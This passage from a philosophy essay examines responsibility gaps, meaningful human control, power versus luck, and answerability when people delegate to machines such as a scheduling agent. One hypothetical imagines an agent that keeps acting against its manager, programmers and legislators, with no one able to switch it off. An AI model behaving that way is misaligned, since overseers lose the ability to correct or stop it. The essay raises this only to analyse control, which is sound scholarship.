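Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people keep control when they delegate only if designers meet certain conditions. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the political and legal debate about autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains that the term is supposed to pick out the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps.

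Having a human present is not enough for meaningful control. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information and too few options to influence what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think a person can do much to cause an outcome and still lack meaningful control, for instance if she does not understand what the machine can do.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts in its environment. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a machine tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

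A machine can get good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program was detecting the snow. It classified new pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The haulage agent had a similar fault. Its weekly averages were good, but it responded to punctuality and fuel use, not to the clinic's need for insulin, so it would have planned the same routes if the clinic had twice as many patients.

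The other condition is tracing. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, at least one human involved in designing or operating the system must understand its capabilities and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. This extends the familiar idea of tracing blame to an earlier choice, because the chain can run through several people and machines. For example, a pilot should check before a flight that the cockpit systems will let him avoid a collision. If he checked properly and the systems still locked him out, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors he relied on.

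Even if a machine meets both conditions, it is not obvious that anyone has power over what it does, because a person's reasons are not the same as her commands. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control on how far the machine's behaviour is aligned with its controllers' reasons, intentions and goals, and changes with them, rather than mainly on a causal connection between a person and a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow that a system may be under meaningful human control even if it doesn't always follow its operator's reasons, as long as it follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as its programmers or the legislators who regulate it.

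So a machine could be under meaningful human control while refusing its owner's orders. Suppose the haulage firm replaces its agent with one that always delivers medical supplies first, because the law requires it. The manager, short of vans, orders it to skip the clinic, and it refuses. He now has less power over the routes than he had with the old agent. Legislators have some of that power instead, provided the agent would follow a new law if they passed one.

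An agent might respond directly to the patients' need for insulin. It would keep supplying the clinic even if the manager, the programmers and the legislators all wanted it to stop, and none of them could switch it off. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on what counts as a human reason. It fails if the relevant reasons are those that the people in charge actually accept, but it may track them perfectly if they are reasons that people have whether or not they accept them. On the second reading, meaningful human control is compatible with nobody having power over what the machine does.

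Baum and colleagues note that the theory leaves open whose reasons a system should track, and which ones. They use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, and distal reasons, which concern plans and values. A self-driving car that brakes for every pedestrian responds well to proximal reasons, but it may still ignore its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

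They propose a practical way to make AI agents track distal reasons. Their example is a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She writes an agenda in advance, containing rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must consult her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of delegating, and if she reviewed only overall patterns, she could miss cases where the agent failed to respect her commitments.

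This looks much more like power, since she can change what the agent does by changing the agenda. But she also has to think of what to put in it. The haulage manager could have written a rule requiring a weekly stop in every village, but he saw no need for one.

### Power and luck

The agent that supplies the clinic with whatever anyone wants would suit its patients very well, but they would have no power over it. The main objection to treating good results as a sign of control is that getting what one wants is not the same as having power. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss Brian Barry and Keith Dowding, two political theorists who make this distinction.

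Barry defines a person's luck as the probability *p* that she gets what she wants without trying. If trying raises that probability to *q*, her decisiveness is *q* − *p*. Her power is her ability to change outcomes in the direction she wants, and she has more of it the more opposition she can overcome. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide more closely with those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

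Suppose a village shopkeeper gets his parcels on time in 95% of weeks, whether or not he complains. His luck is 0.95 and his decisiveness is 0, so he has no influence over the good service he gets. Suppose also that the manager wants the clinic to have insulin, and the agent will deliver it only if he restores the old timetable. The manager's luck is 0 and his decisiveness is 1, so he could have prevented the clinic from going without insulin. He has even more power if he can restore the timetable against the wishes of the drivers and the firm's owners.

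This creates a difficulty for Di Nucci. If a self-driving car takes its passenger home safely whatever she does, she has become luckier and may also have become less decisive. Whether she has gained power depends on when we measure it. Before the journey, she can choose between this car and an ordinary one that she would drive less safely. Choosing the self-driving car raises her chance of getting home safely, so having the option gives her more power over the result. Once she is inside, she may have almost no power over it. A passenger who had no say in whether to use the car, for example because her city had banned human drivers, would become luckier without gaining power.

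Dowding thinks luck can be systematic, meaning that the structure of society regularly gives some groups what they want even when they do nothing. In his example, elections and short time horizons stop democratic governments from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists benefit without having to intervene. He considers capitalists powerful as well as lucky only if they could respond when someone challenged their interests. He warns against assuming that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them from getting what they want.

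Lukes and Haglund agree that this assumption is a mistake, but they reject the idea of systematic luck. Capitalists constrain politicians by going about their business, because a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave. They don't have to intervene, since people can show power by not acting, as the United States did when it declined to ratify the Kyoto climate protocol. Social Democratic countries such as those in Scandinavia distribute income differently, which suggests that capitalists' power depends on political choices. Lukes and Haglund argue that calling capitalists' advantages luck takes those choices out of politics and leaves the advantages unexplained.

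They are right that someone can have power without doing anything. If politicians leave businesses alone because they fear that investors would otherwise pull out, the investors have power even in years when nobody threatens to go. But this doesn't show that everyone who regularly benefits has power. Power depends on what would happen if someone wanted a different outcome and acted on it. The shopkeeper benefits every week, but if he wanted the agent to act differently, nothing would change. The manager could get the agent to learn different routes by changing the score it receives.

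We also can't measure power by asking whether people are satisfied, because their wants may change. Lukes and Haglund mention people who adjust their desires to what they think is feasible, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, after a year of reading weekly averages, the haulage firm's managers might stop caring whether every village gets a visit. The agent would then give them more of what they wanted, even though they had gained no power over it.

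Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, gives a reason not to dismiss good results as mere luck. He distinguishes effective freedom, which a person has when things go as she would choose, from direct control, which she has when she runs the process herself. If a public health programme eliminates malaria, people who would choose to live without malaria become freer, even if they had no control over the programme. Similarly, a patient who gets her insulin from an agent that responds to her needs has gained something valuable, and it would be odd to say that she could have it only by running the agent herself.

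Effective freedom is still different from the power to prevent a shortage. If the firm withdraws the agent, the patient may have no way to get her insulin. A society could therefore give everyone more effective freedom by delegating to machines while leaving power over those machines with a few people. People who defend delegation by pointing to its benefits may be wrong about who has control, even if they are right that it increases freedom.

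### Credit when the machine succeeds

If people stay responsible for what they delegate, someone should deserve credit when a machine does well. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm doubt this, arguing that automation can undermine workers' achievements and so make their work less meaningful. They call the result an achievement gap, the counterpart for good outcomes of a responsibility gap. In reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the claim about gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities.

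Danaher and Nyholm judge how great an achievement is by the value of the result, the person's contribution to it, the effort and commitment she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. Her contribution also can't be mostly luck. In a good month at the haulage firm, every village gets its parcels and the agent finds routes that use a tenth less fuel. The manager spent an afternoon choosing the score. The vendor's engineers worked hard, but on a general product, and they had never heard of these villages. The drivers followed the plan. Perhaps the engineers deserve credit for the product, but nobody seems to deserve much credit for the routes.

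The manager still had power over the saving. Effort counts towards credit, but it isn't a measure of power. Someone who takes a lift to the 34th floor deserves no credit for the climb, yet she has more power to get there than someone who may have to give up on the stairs. Similarly, the manager deserves little credit for cutting fuel use because the agent made it easy. If the agent works reliably, he can cut fuel use whenever he likes by switching it on, and give up the saving by switching it off. He had this power even though he couldn't have worked out these particular routes himself.

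Luck is different because it can remove both credit and power. Suppose fuel use fell only because a new bypass opened, and would have fallen just as much under the old timetable. The manager would deserve no credit for the saving, and switching on the agent would not have caused it. So when nobody deserves credit for a good result, we need to know why. People may have a great deal of power over the result if a machine made it easy, but they may have none if it would have happened anyway.

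Credit also usually requires more effort than blame does. A person can be to blame for a moment's neglect, which takes no effort, but rarely earns much praise for a moment's attention. The manager's switch gave him power over both the fuel and the shortage. If he had ignored a warning about the clinic, he would have been to blame for the shortage but would still deserve little credit for the fuel.

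## The view that someone can answer for what no one controlled

The third position rejects the control condition. Its defenders say that we can rightly hold someone responsible for an outcome that no one controlled. If they are right, some power gaps are not responsibility gaps. The symmetry claim could still be true, since it concerns only outcomes for which nobody is responsible. But it would lose its main support, because the usual argument for responsibility gaps starts from the control condition.

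### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap by two conditions, which are the first two steps of their argument. They use "artificial agent" to mean a company or a state as well as a machine.

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. It is impossible to blame any human for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
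4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. Therefore, if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. Therefore, steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

Step 3 only explains how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the word "fitting". The argument depends mainly on step 4, which applies a general principle they take from the philosopher Bart Streumer, "reason implies can". This means that nobody has a reason to do something impossible. For example, you have no reason to prevent the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, however good it would have been if someone had.

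This principle is the weakest point of the argument. Suppose a stranger pulls you out of a river and leaves before you learn her name. You seem to have a reason to thank her even if you will never find her. A defender of the principle could say that you only have a reason to look for her, and to thank her if you find her. But someone who believes in responsibility gaps can then say, similarly, that the villagers have a reason to look for someone to blame for the insulin shortage, and that there is a gap if no such person exists.

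We could also avoid the contradiction by changing the definition. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, describes a responsibility gap as an absence of responsibility where it is needed. People can need things they cannot have, as a village may need a well where there is no groundwater.

Step 6 is also a problem, because it follows from step 5 only if only humans can take the blame. Suppose a company's voting rules lead it to a decision that none of its members supports. If the company is a moral agent, we can blame it even if every member has an excuse. Steps 1, 2 and 5 are then all true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume for most of their paper that companies are moral agents and machines are not. Their argument therefore needs the premise that the artificial agent cannot take the blame. With that premise, it applies to the haulage firm's scheduling agent but perhaps not to the firm.

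If the argument succeeds, there are no responsibility gaps, so it is trivially true that every responsibility gap is a power gap, because there can be no counterexample. To find out whether anyone could have got the insulin to the clinic, the villagers would still have to ask what the manager, the dispatcher and the drivers were able to do.

### Direct and indirect blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also suggest that so many people believe in gaps partly because they assume blame is fitting whenever something terrible happens. But a sober, careful driver may hit someone because the sun was in her eyes, and then nobody is to blame. They call this the no-blame point, and it casts doubt on step 1.

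Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that comparing machines with adults encourages the mistake. Sparrow points out that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did would face a war crimes charge, and Himmelreich's definition of a gap includes a similar comparison. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that young children are the better comparison, since nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase. This is a fair reply, but if someone had put the toddler in charge of a delivery fleet, we would want to know who did it and why.

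Their point about indirect blame casts doubt on step 2. Even when a driver is too drunk to control the car, we can still blame him for the crash because he chose to get in. You may also be responsible for a crash when someone else is driving, if you sabotaged the car.

To apply this to artificial agents, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators from enablers. Operators contribute directly to what an artificial agent does. Enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, make it possible for the agent or its operators to act. Suppose the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, because checking those measures was not their job, but the enablers are to blame. A fully autonomous car has no operators, so nobody is directly responsible when it crashes,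 but its engineers may be indirectly to blame if they were negligent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a similar answer to the worry that people could use machines to escape blame.

Together, the two points cover every possible case. If the harm traces to someone at fault, that person is indirectly to blame, and if it does not, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can say that blame was never fitting. This makes their position hard to test. Nobody was careless in the insulin case, so they would have to tell the villagers that the shortage was an accident and that they are mistaken to feel somebody ought to be to blame. They may be right, but people who believe in responsibility gaps treat that feeling as evidence, and the only general reason for dismissing it is the incoherence argument, whose fourth step is doubtful.

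### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem with artificial agents is a lack of moral control, which is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. The word "imitate" covers machines that cannot have moral control but could behave as if they did.

They use risk to decide how much control an agent should have. An agent has a control gap if it exposes others to a risk that is morally unacceptable for that type of agent. A drunk driver has a control gap, while the driver dazzled by the sun does not. The standard may be higher for machines than for people, since we may forgive a flaw that is part of being human but not a comparable flaw that engineers could have removed. So a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do is not automatically acceptable.

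A control gap can exist for years without causing an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to close it anyway, which they call the duty of moral control. It is a second-order duty, meaning a duty to make sure that an agent is in a position to fulfil its other duties. For machines, it falls on the enablers, who can fulfil it in four ways:

- They can turn the machine into a full moral agent.
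- They can give its operators meaningful human control, so that the machine and its operators together imitate moral control.
- They can add safety barriers, such as software limits that stop it from taking large financial risks or backup generators that reduce the harm from a power cut.
- They can restrict where and how it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

The last two methods make the machine less dangerous without changing its moral abilities, so it needs less moral control.

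A control gap is an agent's lack of sufficient moral control, and it does not show that no human had power. The haulage firm's scheduling agent probably had a control gap from the day the firm installed it, because it could not respond to a patient's need for insulin. But the manager's switch worked throughout that time, so he had complete power to prevent the shortage. If engineers made a perfectly moral agent and then lost every means of stopping or redirecting it, the agent would have no control gap, but there would be a power gap because no human had any power over it.

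The duty to close a control gap suggests that people have power over the machine. If nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, this duty can fall only on people who can improve the machine, restrict it or keep it out of use.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers, who are in principle directly to blame for the gap and indirectly to blame for accidents it causes. That seems too strong. The vendor's engineers and the manager could have closed the gap, but they had no reason to suspect that the agent would abandon a village, so their ignorance may excuse them from blame for leaving it open.

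### Answering for bad luck

Kiener defends something much closer to the third position. He thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, where responsibility means answerability. He gives a sufficient condition with two parts. A person is morally answerable for a harm if:

- she caused it or contributed to causing it, and
- she had a prior obligation to guard against that type of harm.

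The condition does not require fault, so Kiener calls it strict moral answerability. It differs from strict liability, which concerns punishment or compensation rather than the duty to give an answer.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener supposes that the driver took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the accident. But like all drivers, he had an obligation to guard against hitting people. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to ask him what happened. The driver may have little to tell them except that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, but he owes them that explanation.

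Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and fail to do so, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. Similarly, the driver had a reason to avoid hitting the child, and now has a reason to do the next best thing. If he shrugged and said that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect to the family and add to their harm. Kiener thinks strict answerability best explains why the shrug would be wrong, though he grants that this argument is not conclusive.

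David Shoemaker, another philosopher, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment of his. He did not think it was acceptable to hit pedestrians, and nothing in how he makes decisions needs to change. We could also explain why the shrug is wrong without holding the driver responsible, since anyone who treated the family that way would be callous. But this explanation is incomplete. A witness who gave the parents a kind and accurate account of the accident would have done everything she owed them, and they might still reasonably want to hear from the driver.

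Kiener then turns to autonomous vehicles, whose behaviour many people contribute to, including software engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users. He assumes that they all have an obligation to guard against crashes. Even a small contribution makes a person answerable, though its size may weaken her duty to answer or mean that the victims should approach other people first.

He gives three versions of a crash involving Carol, a careful engineer, and Dan, a careful owner. These examples show how answerability and power can differ:

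- **Two sufficient causes.** A fault in Carol's software and an unlucky choice of settings by Dan each make the car accelerate, and either would have caused the crash. Both are fully answerable. Neither could have prevented the crash alone, but they could have prevented it together.
- **Two necessary causes.** Carol's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes only because both things happen. Again, both are answerable, and this time either of them could have prevented the crash alone.
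- **A cause and a backup.** Dan's settings make the car speed up. If they had not, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have done so. Only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system did nothing. Yet Dan could not have prevented the crash alone.

So a person can be answerable for a harm that she had no individual power to prevent. But Carol and Dan had joint power to prevent the crash in every version. The lorry driver even had individual power, because he could have stayed at home, although he did not foresee the crash and so had no reason to. Kiener's examples separate answerability from fault, foresight and individual power, but none of them is a power gap. That is to be expected, because his condition requires a person to have contributed to the harm, and someone who contributes to a harm usually could have done something else. In a footnote, he mentions that people who reject the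 causal requirement may find even more answerable people outside the causal chain, but he does not develop this.

Responsibility gaps concern blame, so it is also unclear whether an abundance of answerability removes them. Kiener replies that people who have a fair and workable practice of answering to each other may not need blame unless the answers reveal a fault. Some victims will disagree. The families of soldiers killed while waving a white flag might hear everything the commander and the engineers had to say and still feel that someone ought to be to blame.

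### Taking on responsibility

When many people are answerable, making all of them answer would not be feasible. If fifty people contributed to each of twenty accidents, for example, the victims could demand a thousand separate answers. But picking out a few people to answer would be arbitrary and unjust.

A related question is whether people can make themselves responsible simply by saying so. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have both argued that they can, in the right circumstances. This power would resemble the power to promise, which also creates a duty through an act of will. The main objection is that saying "I hereby make myself responsible" cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can now reply that if many people are already answerable, a volunteer does not need to create any responsibility. By stepping forward, she gives the victims permission to direct their questions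 to her, so they do her no injustice by singling her out.

Taking on responsibility may be the clearest case of someone answering for what no one controlled, at least if people can create new answerability. In the version of the insulin case with no switch, no human could have prevented the shortage. Afterwards, the manager goes to the clinic and commits to answering for what happened. The villagers now have someone who owes them an explanation. The shortage was still a power gap, because his commitment cannot give him a power he lacked at the time. Nor does it make him blameworthy, because a person cannot come to deserve blame by volunteering for it. So the case separates answerability from power without separating blame from power.

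### Whether power traces back too

Defenders of symmetry have a good reply to arguments that rely on tracing. If blame traces to an earlier choice, so does power. The drunk driver had no power over the car when it swerved, but while he was sober he had the power to prevent the crash. He seems blameworthy for something he did not control only if we judge blame by the whole evening and power by the last few seconds. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would accept this, because they say he had indirect control.

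To test the reply, suppose a firm installs an automatic medicine dispenser in each of 1,000 homes. Each dispenser has a 2% chance of giving someone a harmful dose during the year, and the failures are independent. The expected number of harms is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. The actual number will usually be between 11 and 29, and the chance of a year with no harm is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or roughly one in 600 million.

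The firm has a lot of control over the expected number. It can halve that number to 10 by installing only 500 dispensers, or by reducing the risk of each from 2% to 1%. But it cannot choose which homes are affected.

The firm had power over each particular harm as well as over the rate of harm. Suppose one of the patients harmed is Mrs Adams. The firm could have prevented her injury by not giving her a dispenser, and it could have prevented all the injuries by not offering the service. But it could not have withdrawn only the dispensers that were going to fail, because it had no way to identify them. It could therefore prevent each harm only by giving up a benefit that it had no reason to think it should give up in that home.

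Now suppose the firm was negligent, because it could have cut the risk to 1% at almost no cost. It is to blame for running a service with 20 expected harms rather than 10. It is harder to settle whether the firm is to blame for Mrs Adams's injury. If the safer dispensers would have prevented half of the injuries and caused no new ones, there is a 50% chance that they would have prevented hers, and no one may ever find out whether they would have.

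In *Responsibility and Failure*, John Martin Fischer (1986) imagines two drunk lorry drivers who run the same stop sign equally recklessly. One hits a pedestrian, and the other doesn't because nobody is crossing. Fischer thinks they are equally blameworthy, although only the first is responsible for running someone over. Luck can affect what a person is responsible for without affecting how blameworthy she is. On this view, if two negligent firms each install 1,000 of the same dispensers, and one causes 14 injuries while the other causes 27, the firms are equally blameworthy, although the second is responsible for more injuries. The degree of blame depends on the rate, which is what the firms could control.

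The symmetry side's reply therefore works in the negligent version, where the firm's blame and its power both trace to its decision to accept a 2% risk. But suppose instead that 2% was the lowest risk anyone could achieve, and that patients would have suffered far more harm without the dispensers. The firm then had a good justification and is not to blame for any of the injuries, yet it had the same power over how many dispensers to install. The reply protects the control condition, since there is power wherever there is blame, but it gives no reason to think that a firm that is not to blame lacks power.

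Defenders of symmetry might object that if power traces back this easily, the people who built the road also had power over the drunk driver's crash. Limiting power to effects that a person could have foreseen would avoid this, but the firm would still have power over the injuries, because it could have foreseen about twenty of them (1,000 × 0.02).

### Frankfurt's challenge

The arguments so far leave open whether a person can be responsible for something she could never have avoided. Many philosophers have thought she can't, and accept the principle of alternate possibilities, on which a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) supports the principle with everyday judgments. We blame Kurt if he steals John's lunch, but not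 if a bully forced him to do it. It also seems unfair to blame people for what they couldn't avoid.

Frankfurt (1969) argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that these judgments do not support the principle. He imagines that Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones is so stubborn that he ignores the threat. In another, he panics, forgets his own decision and acts out of fear. In a third, he would have given in to the threat, but he acts entirely for his original reasons. Frankfurt excuses only the Jones who panics. The threat doesn't reduce the third Jones's responsibility because it isn't why he acted.

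One could object that the third Jones had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty. Frankfurt therefore turns to a case in which Black can make Jones act but never needs to. Black might know when to intervene because Jones's face twitches before he makes the choice Black wants to prevent, and never before he makes the other. Jones doesn't twitch, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt doesn't excuse Jones, because Jones's lack of an alternative played no part in what he did.

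The most common reply to Frankfurt's stories, according to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is that Jones still had a "flicker of freedom". Black needs a sign before he can intervene, and whether Jones gives that sign is up to Jones. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues instead that the stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives.

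These disputes matter less for power than for responsibility. If Jones had twitched, Black would have made him act, so the twitch would have changed how the act came about but not whether it happened. Even if being able to twitch is enough to make Jones responsible, he had no power to prevent the act.

Jones, however, brought the act about, and Black had power over it too, so their case is not a power gap. Even if we replaced Black with a natural force that no one could stop, so that perhaps nobody could have prevented the act, Jones would still have brought it about himself. Frankfurt's case is therefore evidence that someone can be responsible without the power to prevent an outcome, but not that someone can be responsible for an outcome over which no human had any power.

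### Guidance control and regulative control

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses a distinction he developed with Mark Ravizza to explain what kind of control Jones had if he is responsible but had no alternative. Suppose you steer your car to the right. You have guidance control because you actually guide the car. If you could also have steered it left, you have regulative control. Now suppose that, without your knowledge, the steering is broken so that the car would have gone right whatever you did. You wanted to go right, so you steered exactly as you would have in a normal car. You still had guidance control but no regulative control. Fischer thinks that responsibility requires only guidance control.

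An agent has guidance control of an action if it comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism. This means that the way she actually made her decision shows a coherent grasp of reasons, and could have led her to act differently if she had had a good reason to. Guidance control of a consequence has two parts:

- Her bodily movement comes from a mechanism of this kind.
- The outcome is sensitive to her movement. If she had moved differently and the same type of process had followed, the outcome would have been different, provided that no backup cause stepped in.

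Under the last clause, when we decide whether Jones has guidance control, we ignore anything that would have intervened but did nothing, including Black.

People who supervise machines often cause harm by failing to act, so it matters whether the same account applies to omissions. Fischer argued in a 1986 paper that it does not. He imagined a man, Smith, who sees a mugging from his window and decides not to bother calling the police, unaware that someone has cut his telephone line. Smith is to blame for not trying to call, but he is not responsible for failing to reach the police, because he could not have reached them. Fischer concluded that people are responsible for omissions only if they could have acted, even though they can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided.

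By 1997, Fischer had changed his mind, partly because of a pair of cases by the philosopher Alison McIntyre. In both, a forest ranger lazily decides not to start a backfire to stop a forest fire. In the first case, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet, so trying would have achieved nothing, and the ranger is not responsible for failing to stop the fire. In the second, the equipment works, but a neurologist is secretly ready to interfere with the ranger's brain if the ranger seriously considers acting, and never has to. McIntyre and Fischer both think this ranger is responsible for failing to stop the fire, although the ranger could not have stopped it.

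Fischer's explanation is that only the second ranger has guidance control. In the second case, the fire would have stopped if the ranger had lit the backfire, and we ignore the neurologist because he did nothing. In the first case, the fire would have kept burning whatever the ranger did.

McIntyre objects to this explanation. She describes a guest who politely declines a dish of fried crickets, unaware that a closer look would have filled him with such revulsion that he could not have decided to eat any. If we ignore the revulsion because it never arose, she thinks, we come close to saying that he could have eaten the crickets because he could have done so without the revulsion that would have stopped him. Fischer replies that he is asking only whether the way the guest actually decided was responsive to reasons, not claiming that the guest could have eaten them. That is a fair defence of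 his account of responsibility, but it also means that guidance control does not show what someone was able to do, since the second ranger had guidance control but no power to stop the fire.

### What is left of the control condition

The argument for responsibility gaps begins with the premise that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she controlled it. If "control" means regulative control, and Frankfurt is right, this premise is false. Himmelreich's commander could not have prevented the bombing if her superiors would have launched the drone anyway. But if she launched it willingly and recklessly, without thinking of her superiors, it would be strange to excuse her because of what they would have done.

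If "control" means guidance control, the premise survives Frankfurt's challenge, but it becomes much harder to show that no human controlled what a machine did. The haulage manager would have used his switch if he had known about the clinic, and the insulin would have arrived. By Fischer's test, he had guidance control over his failure to prevent the shortage. Even the maker of Matthias's lift seems to have had guidance control over the executive's wait on the 34th floor, since he decided to sell the lift for his own reasons, and the executive wouldn't have waited there if he hadn't sold it.

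This may make control too easy to have. Fischer presents his account as a sketch and admits that he has no precise way to tell one type of process from another, so a fuller version might exclude the lift's maker. But it would be difficult to exclude the manager, who could have prevented the shortage with one switch. If he is not to blame, it is because he did not know about the clinic, and that ignorance would excuse him without reducing his power to prevent the shortage.

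## The view that people can hold power where no one answers

The manager of the haulage firm could have prevented the insulin shortage, but his ignorance may excuse him. If it does, and blame still seems fitting, this one case is enough to refute the symmetry claim, because someone controlled the harm and nobody is to blame for it. Blame and power can also separate when a harm comes from many people who each did too little to deserve much blame, or from laws and markets that leave some people badly off although nobody broke a rule.

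### Excusable ignorance

The opacity of AI mainly affects the knowledge condition for responsibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats as a separate question from control. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* reports, in its discussion of medical AI, that some people infer from opacity that nobody can meet either condition. But a doctor who can't tell how a program reached a cancer diagnosis can still order a second biopsy. She has the power to prevent a wrong treatment, though she may have no reason to suspect the diagnosis is wrong.

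The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that ignorance excuses an official only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official who could not have foreseen a particular mistake can still be negligent if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, an oil executive may not know that a drilling team will skip a certain procedure. But if the company strongly rewards finishing quickly, she should expect someone to cut corners on safety.

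We could say the same about the haulage manager. He rewarded the agent for punctuality and low fuel use, so perhaps he should have expected it to sacrifice something the score left out. Whether that is fair depends on how well people in his trade understood such agents. Suppose two firms buy the same agent, with the same switch. The first firm's agent abandons a clinic when nobody in the trade has heard of such a thing, and the second firm's agent does so five years later, after a dozen similar cases have made the news. The second manager is to blame and the first may not be, even though both had the same power to prevent the shortage.

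Ignorance also doesn't excuse someone who is to blame for making herself ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", and *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies her idea to hospitals that adopt diagnostic systems nobody can interpret. A hospital that adopts one loses insight into the basis of its diagnoses and any errors in them, while a hospital that refuses is left with the errors and biases of human doctors. The paper concludes that people will be culpably ignorant of something whichever option they choose.

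That conclusion seems too harsh. If every option leaves the hospital ignorant of something, and it carefully chooses the best one for patients, it is hard to see what it did wrong. Its ignorance may then excuse it when the system misses a tumour. But the hospital still had power over the outcome, because it could have kept its human doctors, who might have found this tumour while missing others.

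In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem with control itself, and Veluwenkamp thinks this concept can help people distribute control properly.

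In an epistemic responsibility gap, the people who lack knowledge are the ones looking for someone to blame. This differs from the manager's ignorance, since he did not know that the clinic was losing its deliveries. Suppose one of the vendor's two engineers secretly told the agent to ignore small villages, and the log does not record which. That engineer is to blame and could have prevented the shortage, but the villagers can't tell which of the two it was.

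The original insulin case has no such mystery, since everyone can find out what each person did. It does seem to have a control misalignment. The manager had the switch but saw only weekly averages, while the nurse could see the insulin running out but had no switch. On this description, the remedy is to send the manager better reports or give the nurse a way to restore the stop. Neither would make sense if the shortage had been beyond human power.

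The manager may still be answerable. He chose the agent's score, and a firm that carries medicine presumably has a duty to guard against leaving it at the depot, so he meets Kiener's condition for answerability without fault. The insulin case therefore shows that someone can have power without being to blame, but to show that people can have power without being answerable, we would need a case in which the only people with power neither contributed to the harm nor had any duty to guard against it. A motorist passing the depot could have taken the insulin to the clinic if the clerk had handed it over. But if she had never heard of the clinic, it is hard to see what the villagers could ask her to explain. If only people like her could have helped, perhaps nobody would be answerable, but blame would hardly seem fitting either, so there would be no responsibility gap.

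### Many hands

The philosopher Philip Pettit begins *Responsibility incorporated* (2007) with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company that ran it. But the courts imposed no penalty that seemed to match the disaster, because they found no one in the company or on the ship who was seriously enough at fault.

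The ferry had left harbour with its bow doors open, and people could have closed them, so this was not a power gap. It is less clear that it was a responsibility gap. Sloppy people are usually at least slightly at fault, so the problem may be too little blame for so great a harm. Da Silva counts such a shortfall as a responsibility gap. On the stricter definition, which requires that no human can fairly be blamed, the disaster was a responsibility gap only if every lapse was too small to deserve any blame.

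To see how small lapses combine, we can imagine another ferry company where five people each check the doors before a ship sails. The doors stay open only if all five forget. If each forgets one time in ten, independently of the others, this happens on 0.1⁵ of sailings, or 1 in 100,000. If one person becomes three times as forgetful, the risk rises to 3 in 100,000. If all five do, it rises by a factor of 3⁵, to 243 in 100,000. After a disaster, each can truthfully say that her own slackness alone would have added very little risk. Yet any of them could have prevented the disaster by remembering the doors, and a manager who enforced the checks could have made the fleet much safer.

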